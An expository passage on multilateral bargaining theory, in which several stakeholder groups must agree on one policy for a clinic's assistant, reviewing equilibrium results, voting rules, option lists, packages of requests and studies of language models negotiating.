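In the answer-length example with δ = 0.9, patients propose 0.357 for themselves and 0.321 for each of the other groups. Suppose doctors accept and leave, but pharmacists refuse. Patients and pharmacists then divide the remaining 0.679 in an ordinary two-party game, with pharmacists proposing next. Pharmacists would get 0.357 in that round, which is worth 0.321 today, so they gain nothing by refusing. In general, the proposer gets 1/(1 + 2δ) and each of the others gets δ/(1 + 2δ). Shaked's punishment fails because the doctors have already left with part of the pie, so a group that refuses can no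 longer hope for all of it.

In another variant, the parties bargain in pairs. One member of each pair leaves with an agreed share, and the other moves on to the next session. *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution* shows that the equilibrium is again unique and tends to the Nash solution as δ approaches 1. But the terms have to be public. When responders learn only their own shares, as in *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals* (Baliga and Serrano, 2001), multiple equilibria return.

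Leaving makes sense when the parties are dividing money, because a party that has its share no longer cares what the others do. But an assistant's policy applies to everyone, including a party that has left the bargaining. The clinic could reserve a third of each answer for the doctors' advice and let the other two groups bargain over the rest, but this works only if the doctors don't mind what the others put there. The clinic also has to decide what happens if the other two groups never agree. In Krishna and Serrano's game, the doctors would still keep their share, so the clinic would have to run an assistant that only tells people when to book an appointment.

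Even this much is impossible when the groups must agree on a single level of dosing detail, x. A group that accepts x = 0.6 secures nothing by leaving, because the remaining groups could then choose another x.

A deadline gives a unique result even when no party can leave. In *A continuous-time model of multilateral bargaining* (Ambrus and Lu, 2010), each party gets chances to propose at random moments, some more often than others, and everyone gets nothing if time runs out before they agree. When the deadline is far off and the parties lose little by waiting, each party's expected share of the total equals its share of the chances to propose. If patients get half the chances, pharmacists a third and doctors a sixth, they can expect those same shares of the total.

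This is probably the easiest of these solutions for a clinic to use, since software needs a deadline anyway, but it makes the chance to propose very valuable. Ambrus and Lu note that the rates at which parties get to propose could reflect the attention and resources each can devote to the talks. If a clinic let each program propose whenever it was ready, the group with the fastest program would have an advantage. The clinic should set the rates itself, and equal rates would give equal expected shares.

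### Protocols for several software agents

Researchers who build negotiating programs have mostly taken a practical approach, writing rules for whose turn it is and when an offer counts as agreed. *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) describes two such sets of rules.

In the Stacked Alternating Offers Protocol, the parties take turns in a fixed order. On its turn, a party can accept the latest offer, replace it with a new one, or walk out, which ends the talks for everyone. An offer becomes the agreement once all the other parties have accepted it in a row. Suppose patients propose A, pharmacists replace it with B, and doctors and patients accept B. Doctors never get to respond to A, even if they and the patients both prefer it to B, because the pharmacists' turn comes between the patients' and the doctors'.

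In the Alternating Multiple Offers Protocol, every party first makes an offer, and then all parties vote on the offers one at a time. The first offer that everyone accepts wins. No party can remove another's offer before the vote, but the voting order matters if several offers are acceptable to all, because the talks end before anyone votes on the later ones.

Aydoğan and colleagues compared the protocols using three copies of a program that lowers its demands as a three-minute deadline approaches. The stacked protocol gave higher sums and products of utilities in all ten scenarios. However, the comparison partly measures speed, because there was time for about 15,000 rounds under the stacked protocol but only about 3,000 under the other, where voting was slow. In *Evaluating Multiparty Multilateral Turn-Taking Negotiation Protocols*, Festen (2018) later compared the stacked protocol with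 another multi-offer protocol, using programs from an annual negotiation competition. The multi-offer protocol unexpectedly performed better.

Neither comparison tests the effect of speaking order. Aydoğan and colleagues ran every scenario in all six seating orders, but they averaged over the orders and left the question of whether the first speaker has an advantage to future work. Festen calls a protocol fair if each party can make its own offers, gets the same information about the others' offers and can refuse. Rubinstein's game meets all three conditions and still favours the first proposer. Festen treats bias towards a particular party as a separate property, and his framework lets a designer change the speaking order from round to round.

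### Unanimity and majority rule

All the procedures so far need everyone's consent. If two votes out of three are enough, a proposer needs only one partner. *Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Majoritarian Bargaining* describes the stationary equilibrium of the standard model, in which a randomly chosen party makes a proposal each round. In that equilibrium, the proposer offers one other party δ/3, gives the third party nothing and keeps the rest. At δ = 0.9 the shares are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

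As δ approaches 1, these shares approach two thirds, one third and nothing. When parties lose little by refusing an offer, the proposer loses most of its advantage under unanimity but keeps nearly all of it under majority rule, because it can always threaten to leave a party out. Choosing the proposer at random gives each group the same chance of winning but doesn't make the resulting policy any more balanced.

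The voting rule also reverses the effect of a good fallback. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) works through an example that fits the clinic. Suppose each refusal brings a one-in-three risk that the talks collapse. If they do, pharmacists get 0.5 from their phone line and the other groups get nothing.

- Under unanimity, each group expects its fallback plus an equal share of what the agreement adds. Pharmacists get 2/3, and patients and doctors get 1/6 each. For a fixed total, this is the Nash solution.
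- Under majority rule, patients and doctors get 3/8 each and pharmacists only 1/4. A pharmacist's vote costs a proposer 1/3, while a patient's or doctor's costs 1/4, so the other two groups always choose each other as partners.

Without the phone line, each group would expect 1/3. The line therefore doubles the pharmacists' share under unanimity but cuts it by a quarter under majority rule, so they would do better to hide it under that rule. That smaller share is also half of what they would get if the talks failed. Miller and colleagues show that majority rule can even produce deals that leave everyone, including those who vote for them, worse off than if the talks had failed.

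In a test of the theory with 240 students, groups of three divided 100 tokens. When all three players had a fallback of 20, 77% of first proposals passed under majority rule and 46% under unanimity. The gap was wider when the players had unequal fallbacks.

| Fallbacks | Rule | First proposals passed | Average payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | Unanimity | 30% | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 | 83.7 |
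| 0, 20, 40 | Majority | 78% | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 | 95.3 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Unanimity | 38% | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 | 83.4 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Majority | 79% | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 | 94.7 |

A high fallback clearly helped under unanimity. Under majority rule, proposers who included only one partner chose the one with the lower fallback 85% of the time. This lowered the excluded players' payoffs by less than the theory predicts, and the difference in payoffs was statistically significant only for players with a fallback of 60. Those players averaged 28.5 tokens, less than half of what they would have received if bargaining had broken down.

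The results also come close to a test of whether the order of proposers matters. Being the first proposer changed a player's average payoff by less than 2 tokens under unanimity, but raised it by 14 to 34 tokens under majority rule, depending on the fallbacks. For example, a player with a fallback of 40 averaged 52.6 tokens as first proposer and about 19 otherwise.

Unanimity did better on order but wasted more, because failed proposals often led to a breakdown. Miller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because players lose little by making mistakes under unanimity. With fallbacks of 20 each, they estimate that a player who refused an equal split could still expect about 26 tokens, a loss of only about 7. Under majority rule, a player offered half the tokens would lose about 22 by refusing. Programs that calculate correctly might waste less, but that would depend on how they had learned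 to bargain.

### Committing to a minimum

Even parties who never make mistakes can deadlock under unanimity if they can commit in advance to rejecting low offers. In *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024), each party announces before every round the smallest share it will accept. Each announcement becomes binding with probability ρ; otherwise, the party can accept less.

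Under unanimity with three parties, there is always an equilibrium in which each party demands so much that a deal is possible only if at least two of the three commitments fail. Each is betting that the others' commitments will fail. At least two fail in half of the rounds when ρ = 0.5, and in about one round in ten when ρ = 0.8.

An equilibrium without delay also exists if ρ is high enough, but the required ρ rises with the number of parties. If commitments are unreliable, every stationary equilibrium involves delay, because a party gains little from modest demands when the others' commitments may well fail and leave it more to claim. Software delegates with fixed instructions would have a ρ close to 1, so they could probably reach the efficient equilibrium, but they could also end up in the one where almost nothing passes.

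The problem disappears under any rule that needs fewer than all the votes, even if it needs all but one. A proposer can then leave out whoever demands most, so each party wants to demand slightly less than the others, and the demands fall until they no longer block a deal. With ten stakeholder groups, a clinic might accept this rule, since nine would still have to agree. With three groups, "all but one" is majority rule, so two groups can impose a policy on the third. A floor on each group's utility would limit how much an outvoted group could lose, but a group that can enforce its floor again has a veto over any policy below it.

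### A compromise that never reaches the ballot

A party with a veto can block a bad deal but can't put a good one to the vote. This matters most when one party, the agenda setter, alone decides which proposal the others vote on. Rubinstein (2004), in *Problem Set 9 (Extensive Games III)*, asks students to prove that when three players must all agree to a single offer, the player who makes it gets the whole pie, just as with two players.

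Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested how language models behave in this position. One model, Qwen3-Next-80B, played the representatives of three groups, with instructions to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative publicly asked for a plan, the agenda setter then made the only offer, and all three voted. A single no vote gave every group its fallback. In one of the games, the fallback was worth 41 points to the agenda setter's group and 42 to each of the others. The table shows how many points each of the other plans would have added or taken away:

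| Plan | Agenda setter | Requesting party | Third party | Groups gaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, the plan requested | +10 | +16 | +18 | 3 |
| P2, the plan offered | +36 | −9 | +29 | 2 |
| P4, never proposed | +16 | +5 | +8 | 3 |

The requesting party asked for P1, which would have benefited everyone. The agenda setter offered P2, the requesting party voted no, and all three got the fallback. The agenda setter could have offered P4, which was better than P1 for its own group and better than the fallback for the others. Offering P2 instead was poor play because it lost the agenda setter's own group 16 points, and it also left the others worse off.

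The same pattern appeared in most of the 60 games. Each game had two plans that benefited every group and one that gave the agenda setter the highest payoff but left the requesting party worse off. In each game, Ali gave the decision to two copies of the agenda setter. Both saw the payoffs, the request and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw how many groups would gain under each plan, as shown in the table's last column.

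Without these counts, 6 of the 60 games ended in a mutual gain, meaning an agreement that left every group better off, compared with 31 when the counts were shown. The difference is 41.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 18.8 to 58.5. In 26 games only the copy with the counts ended in a mutual gain, and in one game only the copy without them did. The counts added no information, since anyone could work them out from the payoffs. They didn't always help. In the game in the table, the agenda setter offered P2 even with the counts in view.

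The voters made no such errors and always voted in their own interests. Across both versions of all 60 games, the agenda setters made 37 offers that benefited everyone, and all 37 passed. The other 83 offers would have left the requesting party with fewer points, and it vetoed every one. Without the counts, 54 of the 60 games therefore ended at the fallback, even though two better plans were available. A record of the votes would show the requesting party blocking agreement, although it had asked for a plan that would have benefited everyone.

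Choosing a plan at random would have put a mutual gain on the ballot half the time. The agenda setter did so about as often with the counts, but only a fifth as often without them. It seems to have erred by picking the plan with its own highest payoff without considering how the others would vote. The improvement doesn't prove that the counts made it reason about votes, since choosing any plan marked 3 would also have worked.

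#### Changing the voting rule

In an earlier study, Ali had GPT-4.1, an older model, play 12 games with conflicting interests under majority rule and unanimity. Each game offered eight plans, only one of which benefited everyone, and Ali ran each game with and without the messages that accompanied the parties' proposals. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 left at least one group worse off than its fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited every group.

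Requiring three votes would have blocked all 15 harmful deals if the offers and votes had stayed the same. But it wouldn't have produced better offers. Under unanimity, agenda setters put the mutual gain to a final vote in only 2 of 24 cases, and the other parties never proposed it in their counteroffers. In games without conflict, all 24 offers passed under the two rules.

Ali then replayed the earlier rounds and asked the agenda setter for new final offers. This time, Ali told it how many groups would gain and that it should expect voters to support gains and oppose losses. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, the number of offers that would have benefited everyone rose from one to nine. Nobody voted on these offers, so the result shows only that the advice changed the agenda setter's proposals.

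In a first round of 60 games with Qwen, the counts and the reminder about three votes together had raised mutual gains from 1 to 37. Comparing this with the later increase from 6 to 31 would not reliably show how much the reminder contributed, because the two rounds used different games and ran at different times.

These games were small and simplified. Every party knew all the payoffs, the voters saw an explicit comparison of each offer with their own fallback, and one model played all three roles. Ali tested the effect of the counts on actual votes with only one model and only under unanimity. Ali also designed each study in response to the last and made no statistical adjustment for the whole series. The results are good evidence that this kind of failure can happen, but they don't show how often it would happen in open-ended talks between different models.

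#### Who should control the ballot?

If the agenda setter reasoned better, the parties would reach an agreement, but its content would still depend on who set the agenda. In the game in the table, an agenda setter who understood the votes would offer P4. If the requesting party set the agenda instead, its best offer would be P1. The procedure therefore fails the order test even when everyone plays well. If the points count as utilities, the Nash solution is P1, where the product of the three groups' gains is 2,880, compared with 640 for P4.

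A clinic could keep any one group from controlling the ballot by putting every group's proposal to a vote, as in the multiple-offers protocol. All three groups would then find both P1 and P4 acceptable, so the clinic would need a rule for choosing between them, such as voting in a random order or picking the proposal with the larger product of the groups' gains.

Ali points out that always voting on the requesting party's plan would have put a mutual gain on the ballot in all 60 games, although no experiment tried this. That figure is less encouraging than it seems, because the plan with the highest payoff for the requesting party always benefited everyone in these games. Its representative could therefore request a mutual gain every time by naming its own favourite. The agenda setter's favourite always hurt somebody. Both representatives may simply have been proposing their own favourites,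 and a requesting party whose favourite hurt another group might well have asked for it anyway.

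## Finite options and packages of requests

The level of detail x varies continuously, so a party can ask for slightly more. Many shared requests instead allow only a few behaviours. When a patient asks about a dose, the clinic's assistant might answer in full, answer with a warning, refer the patient to a pharmacist, or refuse. Suppose the groups value these behaviours as follows, and both get 0 without a deal.

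| Behaviour | Patients | Pharmacists | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Warning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Referral | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| No answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Both groups prefer both the warning and the referral to no answer, so giving no answer is inefficient. The Nash solution is the warning, but alternating offers can end with a different option.

### Several equilibria on a short list

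Suppose δ = 0.9 and both groups expect to agree on the referral. Patients could propose the warning instead, which is worth 0.6 to pharmacists. Pharmacists would reject it, because getting the referral next round is worth 0.9 to them today. If the policy could vary continuously, patients would propose a change small enough that pharmacists would rather accept it than wait. Here the smallest change patients can propose lowers pharmacists' payoff by 0.4, while waiting lowers it by only 0.1. The referral is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium.

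The warning and the full answer are also equilibria. If both groups expect the full answer, patients reject the warning, which is worth 0.8 to them, because the full answer next round is worth 0.9. Each of these agreements stays the same whichever group speaks first, so each passes the order test. The problem is that the groups' expectations determine which agreement they reach. If pharmacists came to value the warning at 0.85 instead of 0.6, the referral would still be an equilibrium, even though the warning would have a much higher Nash product.

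Van Damme, Selten and Winter (1990), in *Alternating bid bargaining with a smallest money unit*, proved the general result. When two players divide a pie in steps of size g and each player's utility is its share, every efficient division is an equilibrium once g is larger than 1 − δ, the share of value lost by waiting a round. With one-cent steps and 10% annual interest, this covers every division of any sum up to $52,576 if offers are a minute apart, but only up to $36.50 if they are a day apart.

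If δ stays fixed while the step size g shrinks, the outcome approaches Rubinstein's result. The gap between a first proposer's best and worst equilibrium shares is less than g/(1 − δ), so at δ = 0.9 it is below 0.1 with steps of 0.01 and below 0.01 with steps of 0.001. Van Damme and colleagues conclude that Rubinstein's model is unbalanced because it relies on a tiny loss from delay but ignores a smallest unit that is just as tiny. They doubt that either affects real bargainers much. A clinic's list of four behaviours is different because its steps are large.

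This undercuts two pieces of advice that work for a dial. One was to set a high cap on the number of rounds. On the clinic's list at δ = 0.9, the group due to propose in the last round gets its favourite behaviour however high the cap is, because the other group can never offer it another behaviour that is better for it than waiting.

The other was to set δ close to 1, but a much lower δ works better here. At δ = 0.55, pharmacists accept the warning, since even their favourite outcome next round is worth only 0.55 today. Patients can therefore count on getting the warning when they propose. Waiting a round for it is worth 0.44 to them, so they turn down the referral, which is worth 0.4. The warning is then the only equilibrium outcome, whoever starts. But the clinic would need to know the utilities to find this value of δ, and a single mistaken refusal would have a 45% chance of ending the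 talks.

### Offering each option only once

A different rule gives a single answer without δ. The parties take turns offering an option, and a rejected option can't be offered again. If only one option remains, it becomes the agreement. Anbarci (1993), in *Noncooperative Foundations of the Area Monotonic Solution*, showed that this game has a unique equilibrium outcome. Hazon, Erlich and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences*, gave a fast way to compute the strategies from rankings alone, assuming that both parties prefer any agreement to none.

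The outcome depends mainly on how many offers each party can turn down. If pharmacists go first, patients answer the first and third offers, so they can avoid their two least favourite behaviours, the referral and no answer. Pharmacists answer only the second offer, so they can avoid the full answer, which leaves the warning. If patients go first, they start by proposing that the assistant give no answer, which pharmacists turn down. Each group can then avoid its least favourite of the remaining three behaviours, which again leaves the warning.

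Hazon and colleagues link this outcome to a compromise rule. Both parties read down their rankings at the same pace until they have both reached the same option. In the clinic, each group's top two include the warning, so the rule selects it. Sometimes the parties reach two shared options at once, and the rule selects both. The equilibrium is always one of the selected options, so changing who moves first can at most switch the result between those two.

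That switch can still matter. With the four evenly spaced settings of x from the concession example, the groups' rankings are exactly opposed, and the result is 1/3 if patients go first and 2/3 if pharmacists do. Going first is a disadvantage because the other side can turn down one more offer. Adding a fifth behaviour that both groups rank last, such as answering in Latin, can therefore change the policy. If patients go first, they can open by offering Latin, which leaves pharmacists to go first on the original four settings, and the result moves from 1/3 to 2/3.

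Near-copies of an option do more damage. When the groups rank the options in opposite orders and the number of options is odd, the protocol selects the middle one. It picks 0.5 from the settings 0, 0.5 and 1, but 0.9 if someone adds 0.9 and 0.95 to the list. Anbarci's limit result also depends on the list. If the options are spread evenly over all the pairs of utilities the groups could reach, the outcome approaches a point where equally many options are better for each side. In the clinic, with the original utilities, that point is x = 0.645, close to the Nash solution of 0.667. But if the options are evenly spaced settings of the dial, the outcome approaches 0.5 whether the pharmacists' utility is √(1−x) or 1−x. Whoever drafts the list therefore has a form of agenda control, even though the groups can offer any option on it.

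The protocol's best feature is that it protects a party that knows nothing about the other side. A party can guarantee itself a result from the top half of its own ranking by never offering or accepting anything from roughly the bottom half. In the clinic, if the pharmacists go first and both groups follow this rule, they will agree on the warning.

People also do well with this protocol. Hazon and colleagues had 150 participants negotiate over seven cities for a company retreat, with both sides' rankings visible. When people negotiated with each other, the equilibrium city was the most common result in eight of ten problems. They used shortcuts, exchanging 2.2 offers on average, where the equilibrium strategies would have taken seven. The shortcuts worked less well against a program that followed those strategies. In one problem, about a quarter of participants offered their own favourite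 too early. The program rejected it, which removed it from the list, and then steered the talks to its own favourite. In seven of the ten problems, the program did significantly better than people in the same role. A clinic that used this protocol would want both groups to have equally capable negotiators.

### Randomising between behaviours

Hazon and colleagues exclude lotteries, but software can easily use them. If the assistant gives the warning with probability q and the referral otherwise, patients get 0.4 + 0.4q on average and pharmacists get 1 − 0.4q. The product of these two averages is highest at q = 0.75, where each group averages 0.7.

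Mixing gives the groups a continuous range of options again, so Rubinstein's model again predicts a single agreement. At δ = 0.9, the groups agree on a policy that gives the warning 84% of the time if patients propose first and 66% if pharmacists do. At δ = 0.99, the figures are 76% and 74%. The result also changes gradually as the parties' preferences change. If the pharmacists' value for the warning fell from 0.6 to 0.5, the Nash solution would move from 75% warnings to 50%. Without mixing, the warning and the referral would then tie.

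A random draw could give two patients different replies to the same question on the same day. Equal odds justify this better for scarce goods, where somebody has to go without, than for an assistant that could easily give everyone the same reply. The odds are also hard to enforce, because a patient who asks three times has a 98% chance of seeing the warning version, with its dose, at least once. The clinic could draw once per patient and keep to the result, but then some patients would always get referrals for no reason connected with their care.

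In this example, the benefit of mixing hardly justifies the trouble. It raises the product from 0.48 to 0.49 and, compared with always giving the warning, only moves utility from patients to pharmacists. The case for randomising is stronger when the list contains only extreme options. Even then, the clinic can often sort questions by a relevant difference instead of by chance, for example by referring the riskiest quarter and answering the rest with a warning. If the groups care about different questions, this can make both better off than a lottery would.

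### Trading across requests

Suppose the policy covers two types of request, doses of common painkillers and doses adjusted for kidney disease. Getting their way on painkillers is worth 3 to patients and 1 to pharmacists. Getting their way on kidney doses is worth 1 to patients and 3 to pharmacists. A party that loses on a request type gets 0 for it.

If the clinic tosses a separate coin for each type of request, each group gets 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 on average. If patients decide painkillers and pharmacists decide kidney doses, each group gets 3. If patients decide both, they get 4 and pharmacists get 0. Each coin toss is efficient for its own request, since neither group could gain on that request without the other losing. The two tosses together are inefficient, because both groups would gain by trading control of one request for control of the other. The Nash solution chooses this trade when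 it is applied to both requests at once, but chooses the two coin tosses when it is applied to each request separately.

Packages also give the groups a finer range of options, which removes much of the need for lotteries. With four behaviours for each of ten request types, the groups can choose among more than a million policies, most of which treat like requests alike.

They also create problems. Patients could exaggerate how much they care about kidney doses to win concessions for giving them up. If they reported that kidney doses mattered twice as much to them as painkillers, the Nash solution would give them painkillers and a quarter of the decisions on kidney doses. Their true utility would rise to 3.25 and the pharmacists' would fall to 2.25. The values also depend on how often each request comes up, so a balanced deal may become lopsided within months if those frequencies change.

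A more serious worry is that patients have different needs. Under the package, people with kidney disease lose the answers they need so that other patients can read about painkillers. The group's average utility rises from 2 to 3, but a patient who asks only about kidney doses goes from getting answers half the time to never getting them. Setting a minimum utility for each kind of patient, and not only for each group, would limit such trades.

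### When the order of requests matters

Flamini, in *Strategic Effects and Incentives in Multi-issue Bargaining Games*, studies parties who must settle one issue before starting the next. The clinic's numbers fit this model if the groups bargain over the odds of winning each request type. Suppose both groups are equally patient, a refusal loses them almost nothing, and the second round of talks follows immediately.

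| Procedure | Patients | Pharmacists |
|---|---|---|
| Separate coin tosses | 2 | 2 |
| Painkillers first, then kidney doses | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Kidney doses first, then painkillers | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| One package | 3 | 3 |

The groups split whichever type comes second evenly. When painkillers come first, pharmacists therefore expect 1.5 from the later talks on kidney doses and can win at most 1 on painkillers. Holding out over painkillers delays the talks they care about, so they give in completely. If kidney doses come first, pharmacists have the advantage instead. Unlike the effect of speaking first, this effect doesn't fade as δ approaches 1. *Multi-Issue Bargaining with Endogenous Agenda* (Inderst, 1998) shows more generally that the order of issues matters even when the parties are arbitrarily patient. A clinic's policy could therefore pass the order test for speakers and still depend on which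 request came up first.

The effect requires different priorities and a link between the talks. If both groups valued painkillers at 3 and kidney doses at 1, they would split each type evenly in either order. If the second talks were so far off that they counted for little, pharmacists would have less reason to give in on painkillers, and the split would move back towards half. If the talks were fully independent, so that failing in one had no effect on the other, each group would get a value of 2 in either order.

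Parties with different priorities have reason to fight over the order in which issues are settled. *The importance of the agenda in bargaining* (1990) uses this to explain why negotiators bargain over the agenda, and shows that settling issues one at a time can leave both sides worse off than necessary. Inderst argues that parties who are free to choose should usually bargain over packages, although such talks can have several equilibria, some with long delays.

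Packages are less attractive when the parties don't know whether a deal on every issue is possible. Heifetz and Ponsati, in *All in good time*, point out that settling issues separately avoids tying a good deal on one issue to a bad deal on another, and keeps a hard issue from delaying an easy one. In the clinic, the two groups could adopt a painkiller policy they both like without first settling their argument about kidney doses.

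If the groups negotiate one issue at a time, the best order depends on what makes an issue difficult. *Negotiations in multi-issue committees* (1997) recommends starting with the most important issues, and Flamini's *First Things First?* reaches the same conclusion for parties who agree on what is important. But if a refusal on some issue might end the talks, Flamini finds that both sides do better to leave it until later, however important it is.

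When agreements take effect also matters. In *The Game of Negotiations*, Busch and Horstmann (1999) consider a buyer who privately knows the value of one of two goods. When the parties bargain over one good at a time, the buyer concedes on the first to show that the private value is low. If each agreement takes effect immediately, the parties bargain first over the good whose value they both know. If no agreement takes effect until everything is settled, they start with the larger issue whenever the order matters. Both sides prefer agreements to take effect as they are reached.

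New kinds of request will keep appearing, and the groups can't trade over them in advance. Acharya and Ortner (2013), in *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, show that parties who expect a second issue may deliberately leave part of the first unsettled so that they have something to trade later. With the clinic's three-to-one priorities and δ = 0.9, by their formulas the groups would hold back 27% of the first issue whenever the second has more than about a 3% chance of arriving each round. An unfinished policy may therefore be a reasonable choice by the groups rather than a failure of the procedure. If the groups could commit in advance to how they would divide the second issue, they would settle both at the start.

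### Preferences that parties will not trade

Packages work only if each party would give up some of one thing for enough of another. Suppose pharmacists hold on principle that the assistant must never give kidney doses without a referral. No number of wins on painkillers would compensate them, and they would reject even a 1% chance of a violation. An ordinary utility function can't represent this preference, because it implies that some small enough chance of a violation would be worth accepting for a gain elsewhere.

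A designer might try to avoid this problem by giving the principle an enormous utility, but that fails badly under any method that adds utilities. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises the leading proposal for acting under several moral theories on these grounds. The proposal weights each theory by how plausible it seems and adds up the verdicts, so even an implausible theory can dictate the choice if it assigns huge stakes. In the clinic, pharmacists who reported values of 100 and 300 instead of 1 and 3 would win both request types under a sum. The Nash solution would still give each group its favourite type, because rescaling a group's values does not affect it. Each group would also still get its favourite type if the pharmacists inflated only the value of kidney doses.

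A method can resist inflated stakes and still not produce a compromise. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) tested an artificial agent whose actions were put to a vote between two ethical theories. A runaway trolley was heading for a crowd, and the agent could do nothing, divert it towards two people, or push a large man in front of it. One theory always preferred doing nothing, and the other preferred pushing. Under a scheme called Nash voting, which is not the Nash solution, the agent followed whichever theory had slightly more weight and essentially never diverted the trolley. Training the theories against an unknown opponent did produce compromises, though not always stably.

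Treating a principle as a constraint is more faithful to it. The clinic gives pharmacists the decision on kidney doses and lets the groups bargain over the rest. If the bargaining over painkillers ignores that decision, the groups split painkillers evenly, and pharmacists end up with 3.5 and patients with 1.5. Pharmacists would then gain by calling an ordinary preference a principle. If the clinic instead counts kidney doses as something pharmacists have already won, the Nash solution gives painkillers to patients. Each group then gets 3, the same as in the honest package, so pharmacists gain nothing extra by claiming a principle.

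No package or lottery can satisfy both groups when their principles conflict, as they would if patients held that the assistant must never withhold a kidney dose. The outcome is then the fallback. The clinic can limit the effect by giving each request type its own fallback, so that a disagreement over kidney doses removes only those questions from the assistant and leaves the painkiller agreement in force.

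## Language models as the negotiators

If patients and pharmacists bargain through software, language models will probably negotiate for them. The theory so far assumes that negotiators act on their own utilities and exploit what they know about the other side. Researchers have tested whether language models do this, mostly by having them haggle over the price of a car, a house or a camera.

### Ten terms and a first price

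In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. For every trial, the researchers drew new random weights for how much each side cared about each term, but buyers always wanted a lower price and sellers a higher one. Each party's utility was the weighted sum across the terms. The main experiment ran 100 trials with Qwen3-235B in each of four conditions, in which neither side, only the buyer, only the seller or both saw a ranked summary of the other's priorities.

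The random weights make this close to an interest test on price. With ten terms, a buyer's weight on price determines how much the buyer would give up on the other terms for a better price. A buyer who cares mainly about price should therefore get a low one and concede on the warranty, much as the clinic's patients conceded on kidney doses to win painkillers. If price were the only term, doubling a buyer's weight on it would only change the units.

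Across 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price was only weakly related to how much weight either side put on price, but strongly related to the first price proposed. On price, the procedure therefore failed the interest test. Cosentino and colleagues show these relationships in scatter plots but give no correlations in the text, so it is hard to say exactly how strong they were.

The plots also don't prove that the first price caused the last one. The agents chose their own opening prices, and something else, such as the other terms under discussion, could have raised both. The instructions may also be partly to blame. The sample prompts sort each agent's priorities into "critical", "important" and "flexible" without stating the weights, so two buyers with somewhat different price weights could have received identical instructions about price. A clinic that briefed its negotiators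 this coarsely would lose the same information.

Knowing the other side's priorities didn't reliably help either. In the table, a utility of 0 means a party's worst feasible contract and 1 means its best.

| Who saw the other's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
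| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The seller did not benefit from being the only one with the information. In trials that ended in a deal, the buyer's average rose by 0.069, which is more than three standard errors, and the seller's fell by 0.044, which could be chance. Talks also failed more often when the seller was informed. If a failure counts as 0, informing the seller leaves the buyer's average about the same (0.57 before, 0.56 after) and lowers the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31.

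By the middle of the talks, informed buyers scored above 0.7 for correctly identifying the seller's top five priorities, according to another model that Cosentino and colleagues used to read the agents' written reasoning. But the agents often gave the other side what it wanted without getting anything in return. When the two sides preferred different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car model or the interior got about the same price as sellers who didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

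The researchers then made each agent name a concession and a demand before every offer. Informed agents came no closer to an efficient deal, and their failure rate rose from 13% to 20%. In one exchange, the buyer offered a larger down payment for a better trade-in, and the seller then offered accessories in return for undoing the trade-in. Each proposal made sense alone, but together they made no progress.

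A second model, DeepSeek-R1, gave similar results. Informing only the seller again helped the buyer, by 0.070, and an informed buyer did slightly worse than an uninformed one. The evidence for the price pattern comes only from Qwen.

### Anchoring is not Rubinstein's advantage

Rubinstein's first proposer also gains from opening, but in that model a refused offer has no influence on later ones. Suppose δ = 0.9 and the patients open by demanding x = 1 instead of the equilibrium offer of 0.701. The pharmacists refuse and propose 0.631, as they would after refusing any other offer. The patients accept, and end up worse off than if they had opened with 0.701. If the negotiators are prone to anchoring, the same demand could instead raise the final level of detail.

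Anchoring depends on the size of the opening offer, regardless of who makes it, so a party that opens with a modest demand can lose by going first. The order test, which changes who speaks first, can therefore miss anchoring entirely, for instance if both sides would open with the same figure. To detect it, a clinic would have to keep the first speaker fixed and change the opening offer.

In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) did this with the sale of a camera, one of the tasks in their AgoraBench benchmark. The seller opened at $550 in one version and $520 in another, and in a third the buyer named a price first. The table gives the average price paid.

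| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Lowering the opening price by $30 lowered the final price by $5 to $15, roughly a fifth to a half as much. If the same fractions applied to the clinic, patients who opened at 1 instead of 0.8 would get 0.04 to 0.10 more detail. By comparison, speaking first in Rubinstein's game at δ = 0.9 is worth about 0.07.

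The evidence on who should make the first offer is weaker. Oh and colleagues suggest that buyers may gain by proposing first, and two of the three models did pay less when they proposed first as buyers. But Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more when it proposed first than in either of the other versions. All three models are old, and the results don't include margins of error.

The same study found models retreating from earlier offers. In one example, GPT-4o-mini, acting as a buyer, offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, then returned to $480 and agreed. The monotonic concession protocol forbids such retreats, so a clinic that wanted the protocol's guarantees would have to enforce the rule in software instead of trusting the models to follow it.

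### Who proposes first and who gains

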